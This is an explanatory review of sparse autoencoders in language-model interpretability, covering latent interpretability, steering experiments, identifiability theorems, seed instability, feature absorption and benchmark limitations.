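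One of the researchers then rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activity, which avoids the weakness of the team's earlier ratings of SoLU neurons. A score above 8 meant that the examples were fairly interpretable, and a score of 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons.

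The team also tested whether descriptions predicted the latents' effects. They had Claude, Anthropic's language model, describe each latent from the texts that activated it, then guess which words the latent makes more likely to come next. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where random guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that the latents reflect more than patterns in the text, because the SAE receives no information about the output during training.

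The latent for Arabic script represents a feature that no single neuron does. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. The share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and the latent's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons. A second transformer, which differed only in its random seed, had a latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with the activity of this one.

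A latent spread over 27 neurons could result from either superposition or a rotated code, so the stronger argument for superposition is that thousands of interpretable latents came from only 512 neurons. But counting latents is not a way to count the model's features. One of the team's larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Some of these may be separate features to the model, and others pieces of a single feature.

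Descriptions can also seem more accurate than they are. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covers every "stop" gets a high automatic score, because the score depends mostly on covering the cases where the latent is active and hardly drops when the description also covers cases where it is inactive. The problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose latents are more specific. Gao and colleagues also tested dictionaries by choosing 61 properties that a good one should contain, such as sentiment or the language of a text, and finding the single latent that best predicted each. Latents did much better than the units of the residual stream, although this test assumes that the model represents these properties.

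### What happens when researchers change a latent?

A latent might describe the text well without having any influence on the model. To test this, researchers change its value and observe the output. Cunningham and colleagues used sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They also ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and recorded its latents. Then they returned to the original sentence and replaced its activation vector *x* with

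*x* + (*f₁′* − *f₁*)*d₁* + (*f₂′* − *f₂*)*d₂* + …,

where *fᵢ′* is the value of latent *i* in the Vanessa sentence and the sum includes only the latents chosen for the edit. The formula adds differences instead of replacing the whole vector, so the part of *x* that the SAE cannot reconstruct stays in place.

Editing a few latents moved the output closer to the Vanessa version than editing the same number of principal components, and the edits were smaller. This advantage came from sparsity, since a dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have it. But the sparsest dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, so editing their latents could not bring the output as close to the Vanessa version, no matter how many were edited.

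Setting a latent to zero tests whether the model depends on it in ordinary text. When Bricken and colleagues removed the latent for Arabic script, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. Cunningham and colleagues removed a latent for apostrophes in one of their models, and the main effect was to make "s" less likely as the next token, as in "let's".

*Steering* does the opposite and artificially raises a latent's activation. Bricken and colleagues gave their model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent for Arabic script at its highest observed value. The model produced Arabic script instead of continuing the sequence as it normally would. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic scaled the method up to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They found a latent that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they held it at ten times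 its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

Steering shows that a direction can influence the output, but it is weaker evidence about the direction's normal role, because a value ten times the maximum never occurs in ordinary use. Removing a latent keeps the model closer to its normal state. The two kinds of test gave consistent results for the latent that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely.

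### What do the dictionaries leave out?

Bricken and colleagues measured how much the SAE left unexplained by replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. This worsened the model's predictions 21% as much as setting the activations to zero did, so by this measure the dictionary recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. A larger dictionary with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%.

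The measure can be misleading. Setting the residual stream of a large model to zero ruins its predictions, so even a poor reconstruction looks good in comparison. Gao and colleagues' dictionary of 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens, scored 98.2%. They preferred to express the quality of the reconstruction in terms of training compute. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The two figures are consistent because loss falls slowly as compute increases, but the second better shows how much capability the dictionary misses.

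Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately, within limits. Gao and colleagues found that the reconstruction error fell smoothly as they added latents, but their formula for this trend fitted much better when it included an error that no number of latents would remove. They suggest that this remaining error may come from noise or other kinds of structure in the activations. Larger language models also needed more latents to reach the same error. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. Reconstructions from their dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

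A lower reconstruction error does not always mean a better dictionary. With unlimited latents and only one active at a time, an SAE could assign a latent to every possible activation vector. It would then reconstruct every activation perfectly without revealing anything about their structure. A latent that helps the reconstruction also may not have a clear meaning, so the share of the loss recovered can overstate how much anyone understands.

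A stricter test would rebuild the activations from the written descriptions alone. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that doing this for 100,000 latents on one 4,096-token text would cost $12,500 to $25,000, and a proper test would need many texts.

### What are dictionaries used for in 2026?

The basic sparse autoencoder (SAE) has changed little. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still defines it by an encoder, a decoder, a reconstruction loss and a sparsity constraint. It also lists the same two ways to interpret a latent: looking at the inputs that activate it most and intervening on its direction.

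However, the range of uses has grown. Shi and colleagues review applications in monitoring, steering and editing models, finding circuits, and comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites attempts to remove knowledge from a model, strengthen its refusals, filter training data and build search systems.

Most of these applications either read a latent's value or change it. A monitor reads the value and raises an alarm when, for example, a latent for a dangerous topic becomes active. Steering and editing change the value, much as in the experiments with Arabic script. Research on circuits needs more than an SAE, because an SAE describes the activations at one point but not how the model computes them. A *transcoder* instead predicts a layer's output from its input through a sparse set of latents, so researchers can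 trace which latents in one layer affect which latents in the next.

Monitoring requires the least from a dictionary, since a latent only has to be active when its concept is present. Explaining a circuit also requires the model itself to compute with something close to these latents. Shi and colleagues warn that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well, and that dictionaries whose directions barely move from their random starting points score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. They still conclude that recovered features are useful for detection and intervention in particular settings.

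## When is a sparse dictionary guaranteed to find the true features?

The known guarantees apply only if a network's activations are sums of a few directions from a fixed list. The directions must also be different enough from each other, the features must occur in varied combinations, and training must find the best solution. Researchers have checked some of these conditions in real models, but not all. Even with a perfect dictionary, the simple encoder in an ordinary sparse autoencoder can return the wrong code.

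### How sparsity gets around the impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can identify the true factors from data without inductive biases. Dictionary learning has two such biases. It assumes that the decoder is linear, so each feature adds a fixed direction to the activation vector, and that only a few features are active at once.

A linear decoder rules out the stretching and squeezing that turned uniform factors into Gaussian ones in the proof. Rotations remain possible because a linear decoder can undo them, but sparsity can rule them out. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and only the first is active, with strength 1. The code is (1, 0), whose absolute values sum to 1. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the code becomes (0.71, −0.71) and the sum rises to 1.41. Both codes reconstruct the activation vector perfectly, so penalising this sum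 favours the original axes.

That preference depends on how often the features occur together. If both are active with strength 1, the original code (1, 1) sums to 2, while the rotated code (1.41, 0) sums to 1.41. When each feature is independently active with probability *p*, the original axes have the lower average sum only if *p* is below about 0.59. For two independent standard Gaussian factors, the average sum is the same before and after the rotation, so the penalty favors neither set of axes.

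Both assumptions are about the network, and good reconstruction does not prove that they hold. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three features in two dimensions. The first feature has its own dimension, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second. If the features have strengths (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with the right directions returns the code (0.5, 0.2, 0), which reconstructs this vector perfectly. But in this code the second feature has fallen from 1.0 to 0.2 and the third from 0.8 to 0, so the first feature, which was the weakest, now has the highest value.

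A large dictionary can also reconstruct activations that are not sums of features, by approximating the curved surface they lie on with many small flat patches.

### Coherence and spark

Even if we know the right directions, an activation vector may have more than one sparse code. Two properties of the dictionary help determine whether this can happen.

The *coherence* of a dictionary is the largest absolute dot product between two of its directions, each scaled to length 1. It is 0 if all the directions are perpendicular and 1 if any two are identical or opposite.

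The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than 2*k*, no two different codes with at most *k* active features can produce the same activation vector. If two did, their difference would be a non-zero code with at most 2*k* active features that produces the zero vector. Those 2*k* or fewer directions would then be linearly dependent, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2*k*.

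The three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane have a spark of 3, because any two are independent but all three add up to zero. The general guarantee therefore covers one active feature but not two, which would need a spark of at least 5. For example, the code (0.8, 0.5, 0) produces the same activation vector as the codes (0.3, 0, −0.5) and (0, −0.3, −0.8). An SAE whose latents cannot be negative excludes the last two codes, but this adds the assumption that the features are never negative.

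In *m* dimensions, any *m* + 1 directions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most *m* + 1 and the guarantee covers at most *m*/2 active features. Randomly chosen directions almost always reach this limit. However, a high spark guarantees only that the sparse code is unique. Finding that code may still be hard, and a small error in the activation vector may change it a lot. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is also impractical.

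Coherence is easy to compute but gives a weaker guarantee. A classical result is that the spark is at least 1 + 1/coherence, which for the three directions in the plane gives 1 + 1/0.5 = 3. For 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, the coherence is at least about 0.033. The coherence guarantee therefore covers at most 15 active features, even for the best possible dictionary of that size. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses dictionaries of this size with 40 active latents per input.

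These results apply when the directions are known, but an SAE has to learn them, which requires varied data. If two features always occur together in the same proportion, no method can distinguish them from a single feature whose direction lies between them. Proofs about learned dictionaries therefore add conditions on which features occur together and how much their strengths vary.

### Why would activations be sums of features?

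Klindt and colleagues gave a three-step argument for why sparse dictionaries should work:

1. A network trained to classify inputs recovers the latent variables behind them, up to a linear transformation. This step relies on a theorem that Reizinger and colleagues published in 2024.
2. If the latent variables are sparse, compressed sensing can recover them even from a smaller number of dimensions.
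3. Since nobody knows the true latent variables of real data, researchers have to judge the result by how interpretable it is.

The first two steps rely on conflicting assumptions. Reizinger and colleagues' theorem assumes that the representation has exactly as many dimensions as there are latent variables, but compressed sensing is needed only when it has fewer. The theorem also assumes that the latent variables lie on a sphere and are usually all active, not sparse. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge both gaps.

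The third step assumes that a true feature is easier to interpret than a mixture. This is plausible for elephants and balls, but less so for a feature with no name. Human judgements of similarity also depend on context. Among "apple", "orange" and "android", we would pick "android" as the odd one out when thinking about fruit, but "orange" when thinking about operating systems.

They also offer some direct evidence for linearity. They added a vision transformer's representations of an elephant and of a pink ball, and the sum resembled its representation of a picture containing both. In ten further examples, the resemblance was significantly above a baseline for the network's representations, but not for the raw pixels. A linear code predicts this kind of additivity, though the sample is small.

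### Four theorems about trained classifiers

Zhou and Klindt (*Complete or Sparse*, 2026) tried to close the gap between the first two steps. In their model, *n* latent variables produce an input through an unknown function that loses no information. The log-odds between any two classes, which measure how much more likely one is than the other, are a weighted sum of the latent variables, and *n′* is the number of independent weighted sums that affect the labels. A network with *m* units learns to predict the labels, and a linear classifier reads its units.

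If *m* is at least *n′*, the best possible network represents the relevant latent variables linearly. Suppose the true log-odds of "cat" over "dog" are 2*z₁* − *z₂*. The network's log-odds are a weighted sum of its units, so if it predicts the right probabilities for every input, that sum must always equal 2*z₁* − *z₂*. Comparing enough pairs of classes determines every part of the activation vector that the classifier uses. Under the theorem, the rest of the vector can be non-linear, and an SAE has to reconstruct that part too.

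If *m* is less than *n′*, the best network is non-linear except in special cases. A linear map into too few dimensions gives the same activation vector to some inputs whose labels have different probabilities, and a non-linear map can reduce the resulting errors. But the proof assumes that the latent variables fill a whole region of their space, so it does not cover cases where there is a strict limit on how many features can be active at once.

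If *m*, *n* and *n′* are equal, each neuron of the best network can follow exactly one latent variable. This requires non-negative latent variables and neurons, a fixed total variance within classes, and the lowest possible energy. The reasoning is similar to that of Whittington and colleagues. At the same variance, neurons that mix latent variables have higher average activity than neurons that each follow one, so they use more energy.

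The theorem most relevant to dictionaries applies when labels depend on the *n* latent variables only through *n′* < *n* mixtures of them. If at most *k* latent variables are active at once, the matrix of mixtures has a spark above 2*k*, and *m* is at least *n′*, then the network's own matrix has the same spark. The part of each activation vector that the classifier uses therefore has only one code with at most *k* active latent variables.

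"Enough dimensions" here means at least *n′*, which can be far fewer than the number of latent variables. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the network has to reconstruct every feature, so all *n* features matter. By Zhou and Klindt's count, that network therefore has too few dimensions whenever it uses superposition. In Zhou and Klindt's theorem about sparse codes, the labels already mix the features, and the network only has to preserve those mixtures. The theorem therefore does not explain why a network that needs each feature separately would superpose them when it has too few dimensions.

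Whether a real network has enough dimensions in this sense depends on its task. With 1,000 classes, *n′* is at most 999, which is less than the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so *n′* could exceed the width of its layers. The theorems describe only the layer that feeds the final classifier, but researchers often apply SAEs to earlier layers.

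### How the predictions fared in experiments

Zhou and Klindt first tested their theorems on artificial data with known latent variables. They measured alignment by matching each unit to a different latent variable and averaging the correlations, so a score of 1 means that each unit correlates perfectly with its matched variable.

With five sparse latent variables and five non-negative units, networks became closely aligned, but slowly and not always. Only three of ten runs scored at least 0.90 within a million training updates without weight decay, whereas all ten did with enough of it. Flipping the signs of the latent variables 10% of the time lowered the average score from 0.99 to 0.77, while allowing the units to be negative lowered it only to 0.97. In this experiment, alignment depended much more on non-negative latent variables than on non-negative units.

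The next experiment varied the number of units in a task with eight relevant dimensions. A non-linear encoder predicted the labels better than a linear one when there were fewer than eight units, but both were nearly perfect with eight or more. The result was the same for three distributions of the latent variables.

The test of sparse recovery used 16 latent variables, eight mixtures and eight units, with one to three latent variables active at a time. A sparse inference method given the network's mixing matrix recovered the latent variables almost perfectly, while a linear decoder explained only about half of their variance. Dictionary learning, which had to find the matrix itself, scored about 0.86 with one active latent variable and markedly lower with two or three. The paper's theorem shows that the right code is unique when the matrix is known, but an SAE also has to learn the matrix,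 so the proof does not fully support the paper's claim that its theory explains the success of SAEs.

Zhou and Klindt tested a more indirect prediction on real networks and brains. If two systems recover the same latent variables, a unit in one system that cleanly follows one of those variables should have a close match in the other system. They compared each unit's score on an automatic measure of interpretability to its highest correlation with any unit in the other system.

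The relation was positive for all 12 ordered pairs of four vision networks, and positive but weaker for three small language models. The researchers then used recordings from two macaques, with 58 and 110 neurons in a part of the visual cortex that helps recognise objects. The correlations were 0.158 (*p* = 0.099) and 0.135 (*p* = 0.312), and neither was statistically significant.

The positive results are consistent with the theory, but also with other explanations. For instance, simple visual features might be easy to interpret and common across networks for reasons unrelated to the theorems. The test examined individual neurons, so it provides no evidence about whether a dictionary can recover features from neurons that mix several of them.

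### Where ordinary sparse autoencoders fall short

Cui and colleagues studied a simplified SAE with no biases and no sparsity penalty, whose encoder and decoder use the same directions. They showed that the true directions are an optimal solution when features that share dimensions form opposite pairs or polygons. Even then, the SAE can get the feature strengths wrong. For three directions 120 degrees apart with true strengths of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), it returns (0.3, 0, 0).

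As before with these directions, part of the error is unavoidable, because (0.4, 0.2, 0) gives the same activation vector. The simple encoder adds the rest, and a better encoder could remove only that part. In the earlier example with opposite directions, a better encoder would not help, because the SAE already returned the sparsest exact code.

Shrinking and vanishing stop when features are so rare that two are practically never active together. Cui and colleagues proved that in this limit the SAE recovers the features exactly if no two directions have a positive dot product. If the SAE also has exactly as many latents as features, the solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. For less sparse features, they propose giving less weight in the loss to units that mix many features, but this requires estimating how mixed each unit is.

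The gap between a simple encoder and full sparse inference extends beyond small examples. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2025 proof by O'Neill and colleagues that SAEs cannot achieve the best possible recovery because their encoders are too simple for the inference problem. O'Neill and colleagues also found that more complex encoders recovered codes better.

Nelson and colleagues tested a compromise, an encoder that refines its code over five steps. Each step combines the activation vector with the previous code, so the encoder can correct for overlaps between active features. They first used artificial data built from 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions, either spread at random or clustered, and then activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, and DINOv2, a vision model. For each encoder, they trained several SAEs with different random seeds and compared the latents active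 on the same input. In the table, "agreement" is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either, after matching the two dictionaries.

| Activations | Error, one step | Error, five steps | Agreement, one step | Agreement, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, random directions | 0.318 | 0.001 | 0.487 | 0.997 |
| Artificial, clustered directions | 0.319 | 0.040 | 0.497 | 0.873 |
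| Pythia-160M | 0.179 | 0.148 | 0.526 | 0.375 |
| DINOv2 | 0.237 | 0.191 | 0.585 | 0.356 |

On the artificial data with random directions, the encoder was the main problem. The one-step SAEs had learned very similar dictionaries, and keeping those dictionaries but finding the codes with a slower sparse inference method raised agreement from 0.487 to 0.913.

On real activations, the five-step encoder had lower reconstruction error, but its codes agreed less from run to run. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training the encoder. Another possible explanation is that real activations have no single sparse description, whereas the artificial data was constructed to have one.

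The theorems usually assume the best possible solution, which training may not find. Learning directions and codes together is not a *convex* problem, so training can stop at a *spurious minimum*, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists. For instance, a dead latent stays dead under ordinary training even if the dictionary still lacks a feature.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) cites a result by Tang and colleagues that, with enough sparsity, only the true features minimise an approximate version of the SAE loss. But training might not reach that minimum. Dorrell also shows that an equivalent form of the problem has no spurious minima if the dictionary is wide enough. For *N* activation vectors, *N*(*N* + 1)/2 latents are sufficient, or about 500 billion for a million vectors. At that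 width, one of the best solutions gives each activation vector its own latent, so training could reach a best solution without finding meaningful features.

### Which conditions have researchers checked in real models?

Nelson and colleagues proved a guarantee that is partly testable, because it does not require knowledge of the true features. Two separately trained SAEs will have nearly the same directions and codes, apart from order and sign, under four conditions:

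- Both reconstruct almost every input accurately.
- Reconstructions have roughly the same length as their codes.
- Features occur in enough different combinations.
- The strengths within each combination vary enough.

The condition on lengths is a version of the *restricted isometry property* from compressed sensing, which requires

(1 − *δ*)‖*z*‖² ≤ ‖*Dz*‖² ≤ (1 + *δ*)‖*z*‖²

for every code *z* with at most a given number of active features, where *D* is the dictionary and *δ* is small. It means that any small set of directions must be nearly perpendicular. Checking this for every set of 40 directions out of 4,096 would involve more than 10⁹⁶ sets. The new theorem requires it only for sets that occur when the SAE encodes pairs of real inputs.

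Agreement between runs is necessary for recovering the true features but not sufficient, because two SAEs could agree on the wrong ones. A stable dictionary also does not guarantee stable codes. Nelson and colleagues proved that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents on the same inputs. The three directions in a plane show how this can happen if latents can be negative, because the same activation vector then has several codes with two active latents.

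The measurements suggest that real SAEs meet the first two conditions only roughly. The guarantee becomes exact only as the reconstruction error approaches zero, but the average error was about 15–18% of the squared length of the activation vectors in Pythia-160M and 19–24% in DINOv2.

The researchers measured how close to perpendicular the directions were for the 80 latents with the largest values, before the encoder discarded all but 40. Their score is 0 when the directions are exactly perpendicular. A standard SAE on Pythia-160M scored 0.183, and one trained with a penalty on this score reached 0.114. Eighty random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.10, so the latents with the largest values on the same input in a standard SAE overlap more than random directions do. The score is an average, so it doesn't measure the worst case, which the theorem depends on.

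Dorrell derived conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy, whatever the data. One is that no feature can be active only while another is active. So if a network represents "dog" and "labrador" with separate directions, an optimal dictionary will not keep both. It can reduce the sparsity penalty by replacing them with categories that do not overlap. Full sparse inference would not avoid this, because the penalty causes it.

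He tested these conditions on an SAE for one layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. Among about 3,700 sufficiently active latents, none of the 14 million ordered pairs violated the conditions on the type of text used for training. Some pairs did violate them on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words was active so often in French text that a grammatical latent was never active without it. Researchers can therefore use the test as a warning that a dictionary no longer fits their data. But passing it is weak evidence that the features are the network's own, because the conditions follow from the dictionary's objective.

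None of these checks directly tests whether the activations are sparse sums of true features. Zhou and Klindt say the largest gap in their account is whether a true sparse process underlies the data, and Dorrell considers it unclear whether linear representation and superposition accurately describe how networks store information.

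## Do sparse dictionaries repeat the problems found in disentanglement research?

Sparse dictionaries repeat most of the problems found in disentanglement research, some in a milder form. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models and reported that disentanglement results depended heavily on the random seed, that data alone could not identify one correct set of factors, that scores sometimes disagreed, and that the practical benefit was unclear. Researchers have since found versions of all four problems in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). But many SAE latents reappear across seeds, and dictionaries could plausibly be used to suggest concepts that nobody thought to label.

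### What changes when only the seed changes?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so the SAEs differed only in their initial weights.

Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers first had to match the latents in one SAE to those in the other. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees). Only 42% of the latents were shared. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% were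 shared.

The share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as the number of seeds grew. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. The curve that best fitted this decline levelled off above zero, so every new SAE might add latents that no earlier one had.

Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages. Someone who had trained only the second SAE would probably not have known that an SAE could learn the first latent.

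In the 2019 study, some random seeds gave better disentanglement than others. Two SAE runs can reconstruct the activations about equally well but learn different features, so a researcher has no obvious reason to prefer either set.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a match for each latent, defined as a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures may be higher than Paulo and Belrose's because the dictionaries were smaller and the encoder weights did not have to match.

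The stable latents also mattered more to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable latents are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%), so the team removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair, but removing them still did much less damage. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents often mentioned fragments of words, with "substring" appearing in 38.9% of them but in only 11.3% of the descriptions of stable latents. So what changes from seed to seed seems mostly minor, though this comparison covers only the extremes and leaves out the 38% in the middle.

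Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that unstable latents are different descriptions of the same region of activation space. They tested the idea on artificial data built from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were unrestricted, and the other twenty lay in one plane. SAEs found the eighty almost perfectly from every seed, but latents for the twenty reappeared only about 25% of the time. Many small sets of directions can describe points in a plane equally well, much as rotated axes can for Gaussian factors, so SAEs trained from different seeds learn different sets.

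In GPT-2, the unstable latents occupy a smaller region than the stable ones, and the region is similar across seeds. However, its effective dimension is still roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for the stable latents. Both figures are far more than the two dimensions of a plane, and the researchers say they have not shown that this mechanism explains every unstable latent.

The type of SAE matters a great deal, as their comparison on the same layer shows:

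| SAE | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The newer designs reconstruct activations better but are less consistent. Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK ones and that larger dictionaries varied more between seeds. Longer training improves stability up to a point, but in the TopK SAEs the share of unstable features levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

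One remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the latents they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, selected the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and briefly trained a new SAE that started from them. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Duan and colleagues' heuristic for disentanglement relied on the same intuition, that a latent is more trustworthy if it recurs.

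Changes to the SAE itself have had mixed results. When Nelson and colleagues let latents take negative values, the overlap between the latents active in two runs rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on Pythia-160M but barely changed on the vision model DINOv2. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that researchers report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error, which seems a sensible minimum.

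### Is there one right dictionary?

Even with a perfectly repeatable method, researchers would still have to decide how large the dictionary should be. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any size gives *canonical* units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further. They concluded that small dictionaries are incomplete and large ones contain latents that can be divided.

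"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Adding a latent should improve the reconstruction if it contains information the smaller SAE lacks, and worsen it if the smaller SAE already has that information. Both cases occurred when the paper compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents. In the larger dictionary, 657 latents had no close match in the smaller one, and adding such latents tended to improve the reconstruction. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

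The other latents mostly represented information the smaller dictionary already captured, but in finer detail. Bricken and colleagues had called this *feature splitting*. In their work, a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded plain text.

Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large dictionary to see whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To check such results, they gave a language model the descriptions of the parts and asked it to pick the matching latent from five candidates. It picked correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

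This result shows that directions for related concepts overlap in meaningful ways, but it is weaker evidence that the Einstein latent has no content of its own. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and "famous German scientist" also fits Max Planck. The unexplained 45% may include what distinguishes Einstein from Planck.

The paper's explanation for combined latents is more troubling for anyone who hopes sparsity will lead to disentanglement. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one latent per colour and one per shape has six latents, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with one latent for each combination of colour and shape has nine, and a blue square activates only one. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so a penalty on activity favours the dictionary with nine latents.

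Disentanglement researchers wanted a code with separate latents for colour and shape. A sparse dictionary comes close to this only when it has too few latents to give every combination its own. For example, 100 colours and 100 shapes make 10,000 combinations, too many for a dictionary of 1,000 latents. The best dictionary of that size uses some latents for individual colours and shapes and others for the most common combinations, so which concepts get their own latent depends on how common they are in the training text.

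### How a specific latent can silence a general one

When a dictionary has both general and more specific latents, a general latent may fail to activate on some of the examples it should cover. Chanin and colleagues (2024) named this *absorption*. Paulo and Belrose repeat an example in which a latent for words starting with L does not activate on "lion" because "lion" has its own latent.

The L1 penalty encourages this effect, which Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 words that start with L are "lion", and the network has perpendicular directions of strength 1 for "starts with L" and "lion". The SAE can keep the two directions separate, or use a single latent for "lion" on the diagonal between them. The table compares the two solutions.

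| Solution | L latent on "lamp" | L latent on "lion" | "Lion" latent on "lion" | L1 penalty per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 950 + 50 × 2 = 1,050 |
| Absorbed | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 950 + 50 × 1.41 ≈ 1,021 |

Both reconstruct every word exactly, so the lower penalty decides in favour of absorption.

The gap is hard to notice from the L latent's strongest examples, because every word that activates it does start with L. Finding the gap requires checking a list of words that begin with L for those that do not activate the latent. In this example, the latent misses 5%. If the 30 most common L words each had their own latent and together made up 60% of all occurrences of L words, it would miss 60%. A monitor that relied on such a latent would fail on the common, specific cases, and setting the latent to zero would not remove the information that "lion" starts with L.

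Absorption probably does not explain why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features. Paulo and Belrose point out that longer training increases absorption but also makes these SAEs more alike.

### What do the scores reward?

Disentanglement scores relied on a list of true factors, which nobody has for a language model, so researchers score SAEs by other means. SAEBench (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), now a standard benchmark, combines eight kinds of test. One measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. Others test how well a single latent predicts a labelled concept, how much absorption occurs, or whether removing a few latents removes the model's knowledge of a topic without harming the rest.

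A dictionary can score well on these tests even if its latents would still change substantially with more training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors with SAEs trained on 500 million. Even at 5 million, reconstruction was only modestly worse, and latents predicted labelled concepts about as well. The SAEs trained on less data often scored better on absorption. But in one set of SAEs for the model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents at 5 million and 29% at 50 million closely matched a latent in the 500-million version. Some mismatch is expected, since SAEs trained on identical data also differ, but a researcher who looked only at the benchmark might have stopped at 5 million.

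Which SAE is better also depends on the test. Ghosh and colleagues compared training on activations chosen for variety with training on a random sample. The varied sample gave latents that a language model could describe more accurately in 79% of comparisons, while the random sample was better for reconstruction and for several tests that remove or edit latents. In Nelson and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-160M, an SAE with a five-step encoder did the least damage to the model's predictions but came last of four SAEs on a test of removing misleading correlations. The four were nearly tied at predicting labelled concepts, with scores between 0.906 and 0.909.

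Tests on artificial data with known features show how misleading reconstruction can be. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) generated activations from 256 known directions in 64 dimensions. Some features came in nested pairs, in which the second could be active only when the first was, as with "animal" and "dog". The aim was to map when an SAE recovers all the features and when it merges the nested ones.

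It found neither outcome in any of 200 runs under the planned procedure, or in 3,300 further runs with a faster training method. In the planned runs, the SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the latent closest to a typical feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with it, and recovery required 0.95. At most 4.6% of features in any setting had a distinct latent that met that threshold. The codes also had 10 to 28 times as many active latents as they should have. Training for twice as long changed almost nothing.

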